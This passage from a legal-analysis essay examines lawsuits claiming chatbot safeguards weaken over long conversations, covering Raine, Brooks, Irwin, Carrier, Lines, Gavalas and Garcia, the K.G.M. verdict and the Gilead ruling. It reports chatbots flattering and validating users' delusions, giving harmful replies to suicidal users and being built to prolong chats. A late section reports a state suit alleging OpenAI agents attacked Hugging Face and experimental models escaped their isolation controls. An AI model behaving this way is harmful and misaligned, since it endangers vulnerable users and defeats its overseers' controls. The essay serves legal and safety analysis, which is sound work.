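But the drop from 100% to 73.5% can't all be attributed to length. The dialogues may also have contained harder requests, and "several turns" could mean five messages or five hundred. The argument about testing also makes it harder to show what OpenAI knew at launch, because a company that tested almost entirely with single prompts probably did not discover a weakness that appears only in dialogue. The Raines allow for this by alleging that OpenAI learned of the problem either during testing or in the months after.

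### How the Raines use OpenAI's statement

The Raines quote OpenAI's paragraph about long conversations in full. They conclude that OpenAI had known of the weakness for some time, hid it from the public, and kept the product on the market anyway. They also read the paragraph as an admission that the safeguards fail when people use ChatGPT as they normally do. The wording doesn't quite support that reading, because OpenAI contrasted long interactions with "common, short exchanges", which suggests it regarded the short ones as typical.

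The Raines mention weakening in one sentence of their strict liability claim for defective design, where they argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a product's safety features to "degrade" during normal use. They leave it out of their list of GPT-4o's design defects a few paragraphs later, which includes the conflicting instructions, the lack of an automatic end to conversations about suicide, and the features that build dependence. In the negligence claims, they argue that OpenAI knew about the weakening, kept marketing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and should have warned families.

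The Raines call OpenAI's account of weakening a "distraction meant to conceal the real problem", which in their view is the deliberate removal of the refusal rule. This is a sensible choice for a plaintiff, because gradual weakening sounds like a technical limit that nobody intended, while changing a rule is a decision with a date and an obvious remedy. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT often gave their son no warning even in a first exchange, which weakening over a long conversation can't explain.

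The Raines' negligence claim combines the two ideas and is probably the strongest form of the case. They allege that the instruction never to quit prolonged the conversation, which weakened the safeguards and left a user in crisis with a chatbot that would not stop. They call this a "feedback loop". On this account, it doesn't matter much whether OpenAI intended the safeguards to weaken, because it intended the conversation to be long.

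### The later complaints

Allan Brooks, whose ChatGPT conversations during a month of delusion ran to over a million words, makes a similar argument in *Brooks v. OpenAI*. He cites OpenAI's admission that the safeguards can degrade and alleges that the company also programmed the model to "spur longer, multi-turn conversations". He says that he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him every time. In one conversation of more than 200 replies, OpenAI's classifiers flagged 83% of the replies for over-validation and more than 85% for unwavering agreement.

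These figures show a safeguard that was failing almost constantly rather than one that weakened. Brooks's most helpful document may be an email in which an OpenAI support agent wrote that his experience pointed to "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Unlike OpenAI's public post, which was about ChatGPT in general, the email was about Brooks specifically.

In *Irwin v. OpenAI*, Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. He sent it 1,460 messages in one 48-hour period and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. He too quotes OpenAI's statement, as proof that the company was "hiding a dangerous product flaw". He also alleges that when he returned to ChatGPT after about two months away, it drew on its saved memories, greeted him as "you glorious maniac" and confirmed the discovery again.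 This suggests that memory can carry a problem into a new conversation, which ought to have restored some of the safeguards' strength.

Irwin also attaches an assessment of what had gone wrong, which ChatGPT wrote at his mother's request. It lists failures such as overlooking signs that he needed mental health support. A court should probably give this assessment little weight, because a chatbot can produce a plausible admission of fault as easily as plausible praise.

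Two complaints from 2026 contain clearer contrasts between early and late replies. *Carrier v. OpenAI* concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. When she first mentioned suicidal thoughts, in March 2024, ChatGPT encouraged her to contact a crisis line and someone she trusted. In July 2025 it suggested a crisis line again but, after she objected, agreed with her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". The contrast closely resembles OpenAI's example of a sound first answer followed by a bad one much later, but the two replies are sixteen months apart, and OpenAI had updated the model in between. Carrier's mother, who brought the case, blames those updates and cites OpenAI's August 2025 post mainly to show that the company could monitor conversations.

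Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that in the weeks before it, ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he was Jesus. In *Lines v. OpenAI*, he contrasts the "short exchanges" in OpenAI's statement with his own "foreseeable long-term exchanges" and argues that extended use was especially unsafe for people with serious mental illness. He also brings a claim for negligent undertaking, which applies when a company takes on helping someone and does it carelessly.

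OpenAI's data only weakly supports Lines's inference that GPT-4o was probably giving unsafe replies in about 73% of critical mental health conversations. He bases it on OpenAI's October 2025 report that a model had met its standards in only 27% of challenging mental health conversations. OpenAI was testing a later model, and a test made up of challenging cases can't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

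The design-defect claims in these four complaints hardly mention weakening, and they share much of their wording with the Raines' list of defects. *Carrier*, a case about suicide, even repeats a sentence from *Lines* about "delusional and conspiratorial convictions". The plaintiffs mostly use OpenAI's statement as background that makes the company look bad, and they don't explain how it shows that the design is defective.

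### The argument in five premises

The five complaints contain the parts of the missing argument. The first step is that ChatGPT is a product, which all five assert. A federal judge in Florida accepted the same claim about a rival's chatbot at an early stage of the *Garcia* case.

1. OpenAI intends and encourages long use. Its statement gives this little support, since it acknowledges long conversations without saying that OpenAI wants them. The plaintiffs need evidence about the memory feature, the constant invitations to continue and the instruction not to quit, and ideally internal documents about how OpenAI measured success.
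2. The safeguards weaken in long use. The statement supports this directly, but only for ChatGPT in general. The plaintiffs need to show that the version they used had the weakness. The 73.5% score helps, and their own chat logs could help more.
3. OpenAI knew about the weakness when it supplied the product. The statement hints at earlier knowledge, but all five users came to harm before OpenAI published it, so each plaintiff needs emails, test results or testimony from inside the company.
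4. A safer design was available. The statement shows only that OpenAI was working on improvements. The plaintiffs point to the old refusal rule and to ChatGPT's refusal to reproduce copyrighted books. Lines adds that on 30 October 2025 GPT-4o declined to impersonate a divine being, seven months after it had spoken to him as Jesus.
5. The weakness was a substantial factor in the harm. The statement can't establish this for any individual. It depends on the logs, on expert evidence and on what else was happening in the person's life.

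The evidence for a safer design is uneven. Lines's example is good evidence that OpenAI could fix this particular behaviour in the same model by October 2025, but it doesn't show whether the fix was feasible in March. The copyright comparison shows that ChatGPT can refuse a request, which is a smaller step than ending a conversation. When it refused to make an image of a public figure for Adam Raine, it offered to help him with something else.

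On causation, Lines and Carrier's mother rely on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Barring that defence doesn't establish that a weakened safeguard caused the harm, rather than the absence of a safeguard from the start.

A plaintiff may not need all five premises, because under the consumer-expectations test the design claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew or whether a better design was available. The plaintiff can argue that people expect a safety feature to work as well in the five-hundredth message as in the first, that ChatGPT's did not, and that someone was harmed as a result. OpenAI's statement is most valuable here, because the company itself described the gap between what a user would expect and what the product might do. The Raines make this argument in one sentence about safety features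 that degrade, and it may deserve more space.

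## The view that it is not a design defect

OpenAI and Google accept that their chatbots sometimes reply badly to people in distress, but deny that this makes the companies liable for a defective product. Some of their arguments would defeat any design claim against a chatbot. Others depend on the individual user's history and chat logs, and OpenAI has used several of these against the Raines.

### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

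In its formal answer to the complaint, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but wrote that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause it (Claims Journal, 2025). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI said he had told ChatGPT that he had shown signs of risk, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before using it, and that people around him had ignored him when he reached out to them in his last weeks. OpenAI added that he had found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform and a website.

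OpenAI also blamed the way Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the company's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's terms of service forbid people to bypass its safeguards or use ChatGPT for self-harm, and the company says he broke those terms. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If safeguards weaken in ordinary conversation, they can fail without the user bypassing them. OpenAI's argument therefore applies better to replies he got by deceiving the model than to replies that got worse as he kept talking.

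The total of more than 100 referrals can't show whether the safeguards weakened. OpenAI's example of weakening starts with a correct referral to a hotline, so a hundred referrals would fit that pattern if most of them came early. If they continued at a steady rate until April 2025, they would be good evidence against weakening, but they would not rebut the Raines' other complaint, that ChatGPT gave harmful replies during the same months. The Raines count 213 times that their son mentioned suicide, so there was roughly one referral for every two mentions. A jury would want to know what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time.

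The full logs could settle much of this. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint contained "selective portions of his chats" and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Each side apparently expects the logs to help its case.

If these defences succeed, they would end the Raines' case but do little against a plaintiff who had no earlier suicidal thoughts and never tried to get round a refusal. Lawyers for the industry still expect to use similar defences in many cases. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, predicts that developers will point to existing mental health conditions and outside pressures in users' lives. It compares this with tobacco and drug litigation,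 where evidence that a product raises a risk does not establish that it made a particular person ill.

Arnold & Porter also cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court in New York dismissed gambling-addiction claims in December 2025. The court held that New York law requires a physical injury for product liability. Under a rule like that, a user whose only injury was a delusion could lose even after proving that the safeguards had weakened. A family whose child had died would not face that obstacle.

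### A service rather than a product

OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If courts accepted that description, ChatGPT would fall outside strict product liability altogether. Courts developed that doctrine for mass-produced goods, and they judge services, such as a doctor's treatment or a lawyer's advice, by whether the provider took reasonable care.

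Software has usually been on the service side of that line. The lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that for decades courts generally handled disputes about programs and computer games under contract law, using the agreements that users accept before they start. They add that the recent wave of AI cases is changing this. ChatGPT resembles a service in that the model runs on OpenAI's computers, users never receive a copy, and the company can change it between messages.

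National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this argument will be decisive ("dispositive") if a court accepts it. That is right for strict liability, where the argument would defeat every plaintiff's design claim at once, but too strong for the lawsuits as a whole, because a company can also provide a service negligently. The argument might even help a plaintiff who claims negligence, because a company that runs a service can correct a known weakness for all its users in a single update, whereas a carmaker has little control over a car it sold ten years ago.

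### Google's motion in *Gavalas*

According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025, and his family alleges that he was soon following the commands of an AI "wife" on missions to "liberate" it. His father alleges in a suit filed in March 2026 that Gavalas planned a mass-casualty attack at Miami International Airport before dying by suicide later in 2025, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*.

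In May, Google asked the federal court in Northern California to dismiss the case. It argued that the complaint is framed around Gemini's design but is really about what Gemini wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). In Google's view, such claims have consistently failed because product liability law covers tangible things. Applying it to ideas and their effect on listeners would raise "difficult" free-speech questions under the First Amendment.

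Google also argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Gemini writes a new reply each time, and the user's messages help determine its content. Ladders of a given model, by contrast, all have the same rungs, which an expert can measure.

This objection applies even to a claim about weakening safeguards, which concerns a tendency of the model that researchers can measure over thousands of conversations. A jury can't find that a safeguard failed without deciding that some reply was bad, and that means judging content. Plaintiffs have a fairly good response. OpenAI described late replies that go against its own safeguards, so a jury could apply the company's standard instead of making up one about acceptable ideas. That doesn't fully answer Google's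 point, since the harm still came about through words. The Gavalas family's lawyers argued more directly in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026).

If Google is right, product liability claims over a chatbot's words fail everywhere, regardless of what the developer knew. Its argument would probably also defeat a claim over a missing session limit, because extra hours with a chatbot harm users mainly through what it writes.

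### Imperfect safeguards in a widely used tool

Even if the courts reject both of these arguments and treat a chatbot as an ordinary product, developers can still argue that a product may fail sometimes without being defective. Google wrote in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that its models "generally perform well" in such conversations but that "AI models are not perfect". It added that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The argument has some support in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), where the California Supreme Court held that strict liability does not make a manufacturer the insurer of its users' safety.

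The developers can also point to the product's benefits. More than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), for purposes such as learning new skills and navigating healthcare systems. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, objects to holding creators responsible for harmful behaviour by "a tiny fraction of the audience". He doesn't think a jury should decide, for example, whether Shakespeare portrayed suicide too favourably in *Romeo and Juliet*.

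The fraction is tiny, but OpenAI's estimates imply that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Volokh's comparison with a play also leaves out that a chatbot can change its response when a user mentions suicide. A play's publisher has no way of knowing that a reader has mentioned suicide, but if the Raines are right, OpenAI had software that was scoring their son's messages as he sent them.

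The argument from imperfection is strongest against a complaint about the basic failure rate. It is weaker when failures become more frequent as a conversation goes on, because a developer that knows this also knows when other safeguards are most needed. The argument therefore can't defeat every claim, and its strength in a given case depends on how steeply reliability falls and how much the developer did about it.

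### Whether anyone could have removed the weakness

Another defence is that nobody knows how to build a language model whose safeguards never weaken. National Law Review suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis of design defects, because no particular line of programming produces a particular reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in April 2025 that generative AI systems are "opaque in a way that fundamentally differs from traditional software". Amodei was calling for research into how models work, not discussing liability, but his description is useful to a defendant. A plaintiff normally identifies a faulty part and a better one, which is hard when even the developer can't explain why the model produced a particular reply.

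This argument is weaker than it seems, because a safer alternative only has to reduce the harm at acceptable cost, and a developer can do that without understanding every word the model chooses. OpenAI, for example, rapidly improved GPT-5's mental health scores between August and October 2025. Opacity also does not prevent developers from adding simpler safeguards, such as session limits and break reminders, which programmers write as ordinary rules.

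Arnold & Porter is more cautious. It expects design claims to "rise or fall on evidence of feasible alternative designs", so a plaintiff who has such evidence could still succeed. If no developer could have made safeguards last longer in April 2025, risk-utility claims over deaths up to then would fail, but a family whose relative died a year later could point to OpenAI's own improvements. The defence also doesn't apply to claims under the consumer-expectations test, which requires no alternative design.

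### Ending the conversation

The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide automatically. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, a member of OpenAI's safety team told the *New York Times* that the company had deliberately trained ChatGPT not to do this because users find it jarring. ChatGPT was instead meant to keep talking and direct them to helplines. OpenAI's count of referrals fits that approach, since a chatbot that ended the conversation at the first mention of suicide could have given Adam Raine only one referral in that conversation.

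Anthropic's practice offers the developers better support. In August 2025 it gave two Claude models the ability to end a small number of conversations, mainly to explore ways of protecting the models' own possible welfare. Claude may do this only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. It must not do so when someone may be at risk of harming themselves or others, as *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse* notes. Anthropic therefore had the feature but withheld it in the situation where the Raines think it necessary. This suggests that reasonable developers can regard ending a conversation with a suicidal person as dangerous, although it isn't clinical evidence that they are right.

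A limit on conversation length for all users would have a different drawback. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to their assistant character in conversations about coding and writing, so the limit would interrupt many people who were at little risk.

These are good reasons to reject an automatic cut-off, but they don't help a developer when the plaintiff proposes a different alternative, such as training on longer conversations or having a person review the chat when warning signs build up. The objection that a cut-off is "jarring" is also rather weak, because it concerns what users dislike, not their safety.

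### What an admission proves

The developers' remaining argument is that a court should not treat OpenAI's statement of August 2025 as a confession of bad design, because a company that describes the limits of its product is being candid. Arnold & Porter argues similarly that adopting measures such as usage limits "does not concede liability", and that general statements about safety are not enforceable promises.

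This argument is sound as far as the design is concerned. OpenAI's paragraph on the weakening doesn't show that the company could have prevented it. Similarly, a car manual can correctly explain that brakes fade on long descents without showing that better brakes were available.

But candour alone can't defeat a claim. A car with an honest manual could still be defectively designed if better brakes were available at a reasonable price. Plaintiffs can also use the statement against OpenAI. Arnold & Porter warns developers that their blog posts "can quickly become evidence", and advises them to be disciplined about what they publish.

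## The view that negligence law and statutes fit better

A middle view holds that developers should be liable for weaknesses they know about because of their conduct, not because a chatbot is a defective product. Injured users would sue for negligence, and the state would enforce its consumer protection laws. Few people defend this view as a separate doctrine. It appears mostly in the actions of judges and attorneys general, and the best working example is a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction.

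Negligence is appealing because what a developer knew clearly matters in deciding fault. Carrying on as before is much harder to defend once a developer knows about a weakness.

### Reasonable care and a known weakness

In California, a negligence claim starts from section 1714 of the Civil Code, which since 1872 has made people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Whether a company took enough care depends on what it knew or should have known. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the federal judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the harm.

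Suppose that having a second model read each long conversation for warning signs costs 10 cents a conversation, and that it would prevent deaths that a court would value at $10 million each. If the developer reasonably puts the risk of a death at one in a billion conversations, the check is worth 1 cent per conversation, and it is reasonable to do without it. If tests then show that the risk is one in ten million, the check is worth $1, and leaving it out is careless. The chatbot is the same in both cases. (The figures are invented, and California juries apply a general standard of reasonable care, not a formula.)

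In negligence, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer knew its safeguards weakened in long use, only that a reasonable developer would have found out. This helps the Raines, whose allegation about single-message testing suggests that OpenAI may not have known how GPT-4o behaved in long conversations. A jury could find that OpenAI was careless not to know.

Under negligence law, a developer also gets credit for how it responds to a weakness. A company that discovers a weakness in June, warns its users and releases a fix in August may have acted reasonably even towards someone harmed in July. OpenAI's work on long conversations since August 2025 should therefore help it more against a negligence claim from 2026 than against a strict liability claim from the same year.

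### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, saying she had been hooked on social media since childhood and this had made her mental health problems worse. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected strict product liability claims against the platforms in 2023, so K.G.M. went forward with claims of negligence and negligent failure to warn.

The companies asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. They argued that any harm came from other people's videos and posts, not from the design of their services. Kuhl denied the request in a ruling dated 5 November (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025). K.G.M. had testified that endless scrolling harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert was ready to testify that such features can cause this kind of harm.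 Kuhl left the jury to decide whether design or content caused the harm.

Meta had also asked the judge to rule separately on 20 injuries, features and warnings. She declined because California procedure allows such a ruling only if it disposes of a whole claim. A chatbot developer would probably face the same obstacle if it tried to remove the issue of weakening safeguards from a negligence claim that also attacked memory and sycophancy. A jury could then find the developer negligent without revealing whether the weakening was part of the reason.

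ByteDance also argued that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she used TikTok. Kuhl replied that the jury should decide whether TikTok "contributed to or increased such harms". OpenAI makes a similar argument about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. On Kuhl's reasoning, a jury would have to decide that question too.

TikTok and Snap settled before the five-week trial. In March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. On 9 June, Kuhl rejected the companies' attempts to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Both companies filed notices of appeal in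 July.

One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and this one may not survive the appeals. It does show that jurors will hold a company responsible for features that prolong use, without any finding of strict liability. But K.G.M. complained about features that kept her on the platforms whatever she was watching, while a weakened safeguard causes harm through what the chatbot writes. Her case therefore resembles the Raines' complaint about memory and constant invitations to continue more than their complaint about safeguards that degrade.

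### The Gilead decision

In August 2026 a California Supreme Court decision made negligence look less like an easy way to avoid the question of whether a product is defective. The case concerned two Gilead Sciences HIV drugs, TDF and TAF. Patients who took TDF alleged that it had injured their kidneys, bones or teeth. They also alleged that Gilead knew TAF was just as effective and less toxic, but stopped developing it in 2004 to protect sales of TDF. Gilead denied this. It resumed work on TAF in 2010 and won approval in 2015.

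Although the patients conceded that TDF was not defective, the court of appeal let their negligence claim proceed. The Supreme Court reversed, with six of the seven justices agreeing on the result. Groban (2026), in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, held for the majority that a drug company owes users of a non-defective drug no duty of care when it decides whether and when to bring out a safer one. Gilead's early evidence came from a two-week trial with 30 people, which in his view could not show that TAF was safer. Whether an earlier release would have helped anyone also depended on later trials, regulators and doctors. Justice Evans dissented, objecting that the ruling protects drug companies "no matter how unreasonably they may act".

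For chatbots, the most important part may be Groban's statement that ordinary negligence claims against manufacturers "still require proof that the manufacturer's negligence resulted in a defective product". If ChatGPT is a product, a family that sues OpenAI for negligent design must prove both a defect and carelessness, which is more than strict liability requires. The majority had "substantial doubt" that a manufacturer could ever be liable without a defect but left the question open. Chief Justice Guerrero would have ruled out such liability.

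A plaintiff who sues in negligence can therefore avoid the question of defect only if the court treats the chatbot as something other than a product, as Kuhl did with social media. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service is somewhat risky. If it succeeds, OpenAI will avoid strict liability but will be less able to rely on the rule that a manufacturer is liable only for defects.

Gilead does not protect a developer that sells a chatbot with a known defect. The patients in that case had conceded that their drug was sound, but the Raines and the other plaintiffs say the version of ChatGPT they used was defective. The ruling would be more useful to OpenAI against someone harmed in September 2025 who argued only that the company should have released its October improvements sooner.

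The comparison with drugs is imperfect even there. Groban did not decide whether the same rule applies to other industries, though he worried about carmakers being sued for not offering automatic emergency braking earlier. His reasons depend heavily on how drugs reach patients. A developer doesn't need a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription to update a chatbot. OpenAI raised GPT-5's mental health scores sharply in about seven weeks, while Gilead needed five years to get TAF approved.

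Groban also explained when a company's conduct is morally blameworthy, one of the factors California courts weigh in deciding whether a duty exists. One example is a company that has actual knowledge of a hidden danger and fails to take reasonable measures against it. If OpenAI knew before August 2025 that its safeguards weakened in long use, that description fits quite well, provided OpenAI could have done something practical about it.

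### Negligent undertaking

OpenAI might also argue that it owed no duty to a user who was already suicidal, because ChatGPT at worst failed to help. American law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers. As Groban noted, the ordinary duty of care falls on those who create a risk or make someone's position worse. The doctrine of negligent undertaking fills part of this gap by requiring anyone who undertakes to protect another person to use reasonable care, even if they had no duty to start.

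The plaintiff must show that the company took on a service that it should have recognised as necessary for someone's protection, that it performed the service carelessly, and that physical harm followed. The carelessness must also have increased the risk, or the person must have been harmed by relying on the service. A safeguard that works early and fails late fits the reliance rule well, because someone who has had weeks of sensible replies has some reason to trust the next one.

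Michael Lines's complaint, filed by Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel, makes seven claims. The first two are for strict liability and the last is for negligent undertaking, so Lines is using both approaches. His best evidence of reliance may be a March 2025 exchange in which he told ChatGPT that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion" and it described doubt as "part of the journey". He seems to have been using the chatbot to check his own judgement.

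Later that month he asked for help, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm not going anywhere." A court may hesitate to treat this as a promise by OpenAI, since nobody at the company wrote it. OpenAI's decision to train the model to recognise suicidal intent and direct people to help is a stronger basis for a duty. But the duty covers only what the company took on, and directing people to a crisis line is much less than undertaking to keep them safe. Lines also can't have relied on OpenAI's August 2025 account of its safeguards, which came out five months after his suicide attempt. And because the rule requires physical harm, it would not help a user whose only injury was a delusion.

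### Enforcement by the state

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over inadequate safeguards, but his suit concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, rather than long chats. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days in July, according to the filing as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that experimental models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

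California Attorney General Bonta's reasoning resembles the argument about a known weakness. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. He also writes that OpenAI puts safeguards in its publicly released models and removes them for experiments. OpenAI might quote that statement in the ChatGPT cases, but it doesn't help show that the safeguards last.

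The suit relies on public nuisance and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither requires a defective product or an injured user. Penalties under the competition law are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, but they would total $5 billion if it counted a million misled users the same way.

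Court orders to change how OpenAI operates may matter more than the penalties. But private plaintiffs, such as a bereaved family, can use the competition law only to seek an order or the return of their money, not damages for an injury.

Florida's suit of 1 June 2026 is more relevant to long conversations. Florida accuses OpenAI of offering a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. But its claims go beyond negligence and consumer law to include strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

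In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots and ordered OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and several others to provide information. The inquiry does not establish that any company broke the law. The commission can act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones, meaning those likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. If only the developer knows about a weakness, the injury could fairly easily count as one that consumers can't reasonably avoid, because they don't know about the danger. The commission would also have to weigh the injury against the benefits, much as a design-defect claim requires.

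### Evidence inside the company and slow legislation

Plaintiffs who claim negligence depend on evidence that the defendant holds. They need test results, emails and testimony to show what the company knew and how it responded. In a strict liability claim, a chat log and a good expert might provide much of the proof. Even a state can struggle to get the company's internal records. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted documents.

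Plaintiffs who want punitive damages have to look for this evidence anyway, and those in the coordinated ChatGPT cases can share the cost. The more basic objection is that negligence leaves victims with nothing if the developer tested carefully and still missed the weakness. People who favour negligence accept that result because the company did nothing wrong, while those who favour strict liability think the company should pay because it earns money from the product and can spread the cost over all its users.

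Legislation tends to come late. California's statute on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026, after the deaths of Adam Raine and Alice Carrier. Broad laws such as the Unfair Competition Law were already in force, but they don't specify how reliable a developer's safeguards must be after 500 messages. A legislature could set a minimum reliability, but it would need a stable way to measure reliability, and OpenAI's own tests have given the same model quite different scores within a few weeks.

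## Whether Section 230, free speech or the meaning of "product" blocks the claim

OpenAI could win the coordinated ChatGPT cases without any court deciding whether its safeguards weaken. If ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims fail. If Section 230 covers its replies, or the First Amendment protects them, the negligence claims may fail too. Developers usually raise these defences in a motion to dismiss or a demurrer, and in deciding either one the judge has to assume the complaint is true. A plaintiff who gets past that stage can start gathering evidence, but the developer can raise the same defences again later.

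### *Garcia* and the app as a product

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue.

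Character Technologies argued that its app was a service rather than a product. Florida's strict liability rule does not define "product", and the Restatement it follows gives only tangible examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", but includes other items that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and rejected product claims over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But Conway cited a Florida trial court's 2022 decision that Lyft's app was a product. The app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit the plaintiff, and the ideas in the app had nothing to do with the accident.

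In her complaint, Garcia objected to what the characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She accepted that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but wrote that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

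That reasoning favors plaintiffs. Every bad reply is possible only because of how someone designed the model, so taken literally, the reasoning would make any complaint about content a complaint about design too. Conway can't have meant that, since she excluded ideas and expressions. But she did not explain how to classify a defect that is a tendency to write certain things.

One of Conway's examples, the age check, has nothing to do with the text of a conversation. But she also counted human mannerisms as design, and those do appear in the text, as when a character writes "Uhm" to show nervousness. A weakening safeguard is more like a mannerism than a missing age check, since it too is a trained habit that appears only in the model's text. *Garcia* therefore gives some support to a claim about weakening, provided that the plaintiff presents the replies as evidence of the habit.

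Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says it confirms that courts are extending "function-focused, design-centric analysis" from social media to AI systems. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* calls it "another indication of a possible shift". The more cautious description seems right for one trial judge's decision on untested allegations. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning.

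Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's design and gave the developer essential computing infrastructure. If one company builds a chatbot on another's model, and the model's safety training weakens in long conversations, an injured user might therefore sue both companies.

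### Two California rulings on social media

The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in California, where two judges reached different results in social media cases within five weeks of each other. In *Social Media Cases*, dated 13 October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled on a complaint with 13 claims against the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. She held that the platforms were not products, which ended the strict liability claims. But she allowed a negligence claim to proceed against all the companies and a concealment claim against Meta, and held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claim.

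Kuhl's ruling shows that much of a case can survive even when the court rejects the plaintiff's argument that the defendant's service is a "product". The complaint proposed safer designs, including default limits on the length and frequency of sessions. Such limits are also an obvious proposal for a chatbot whose safeguards weaken in long use. In the K.G.M. trial, which came out of the same proceeding, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

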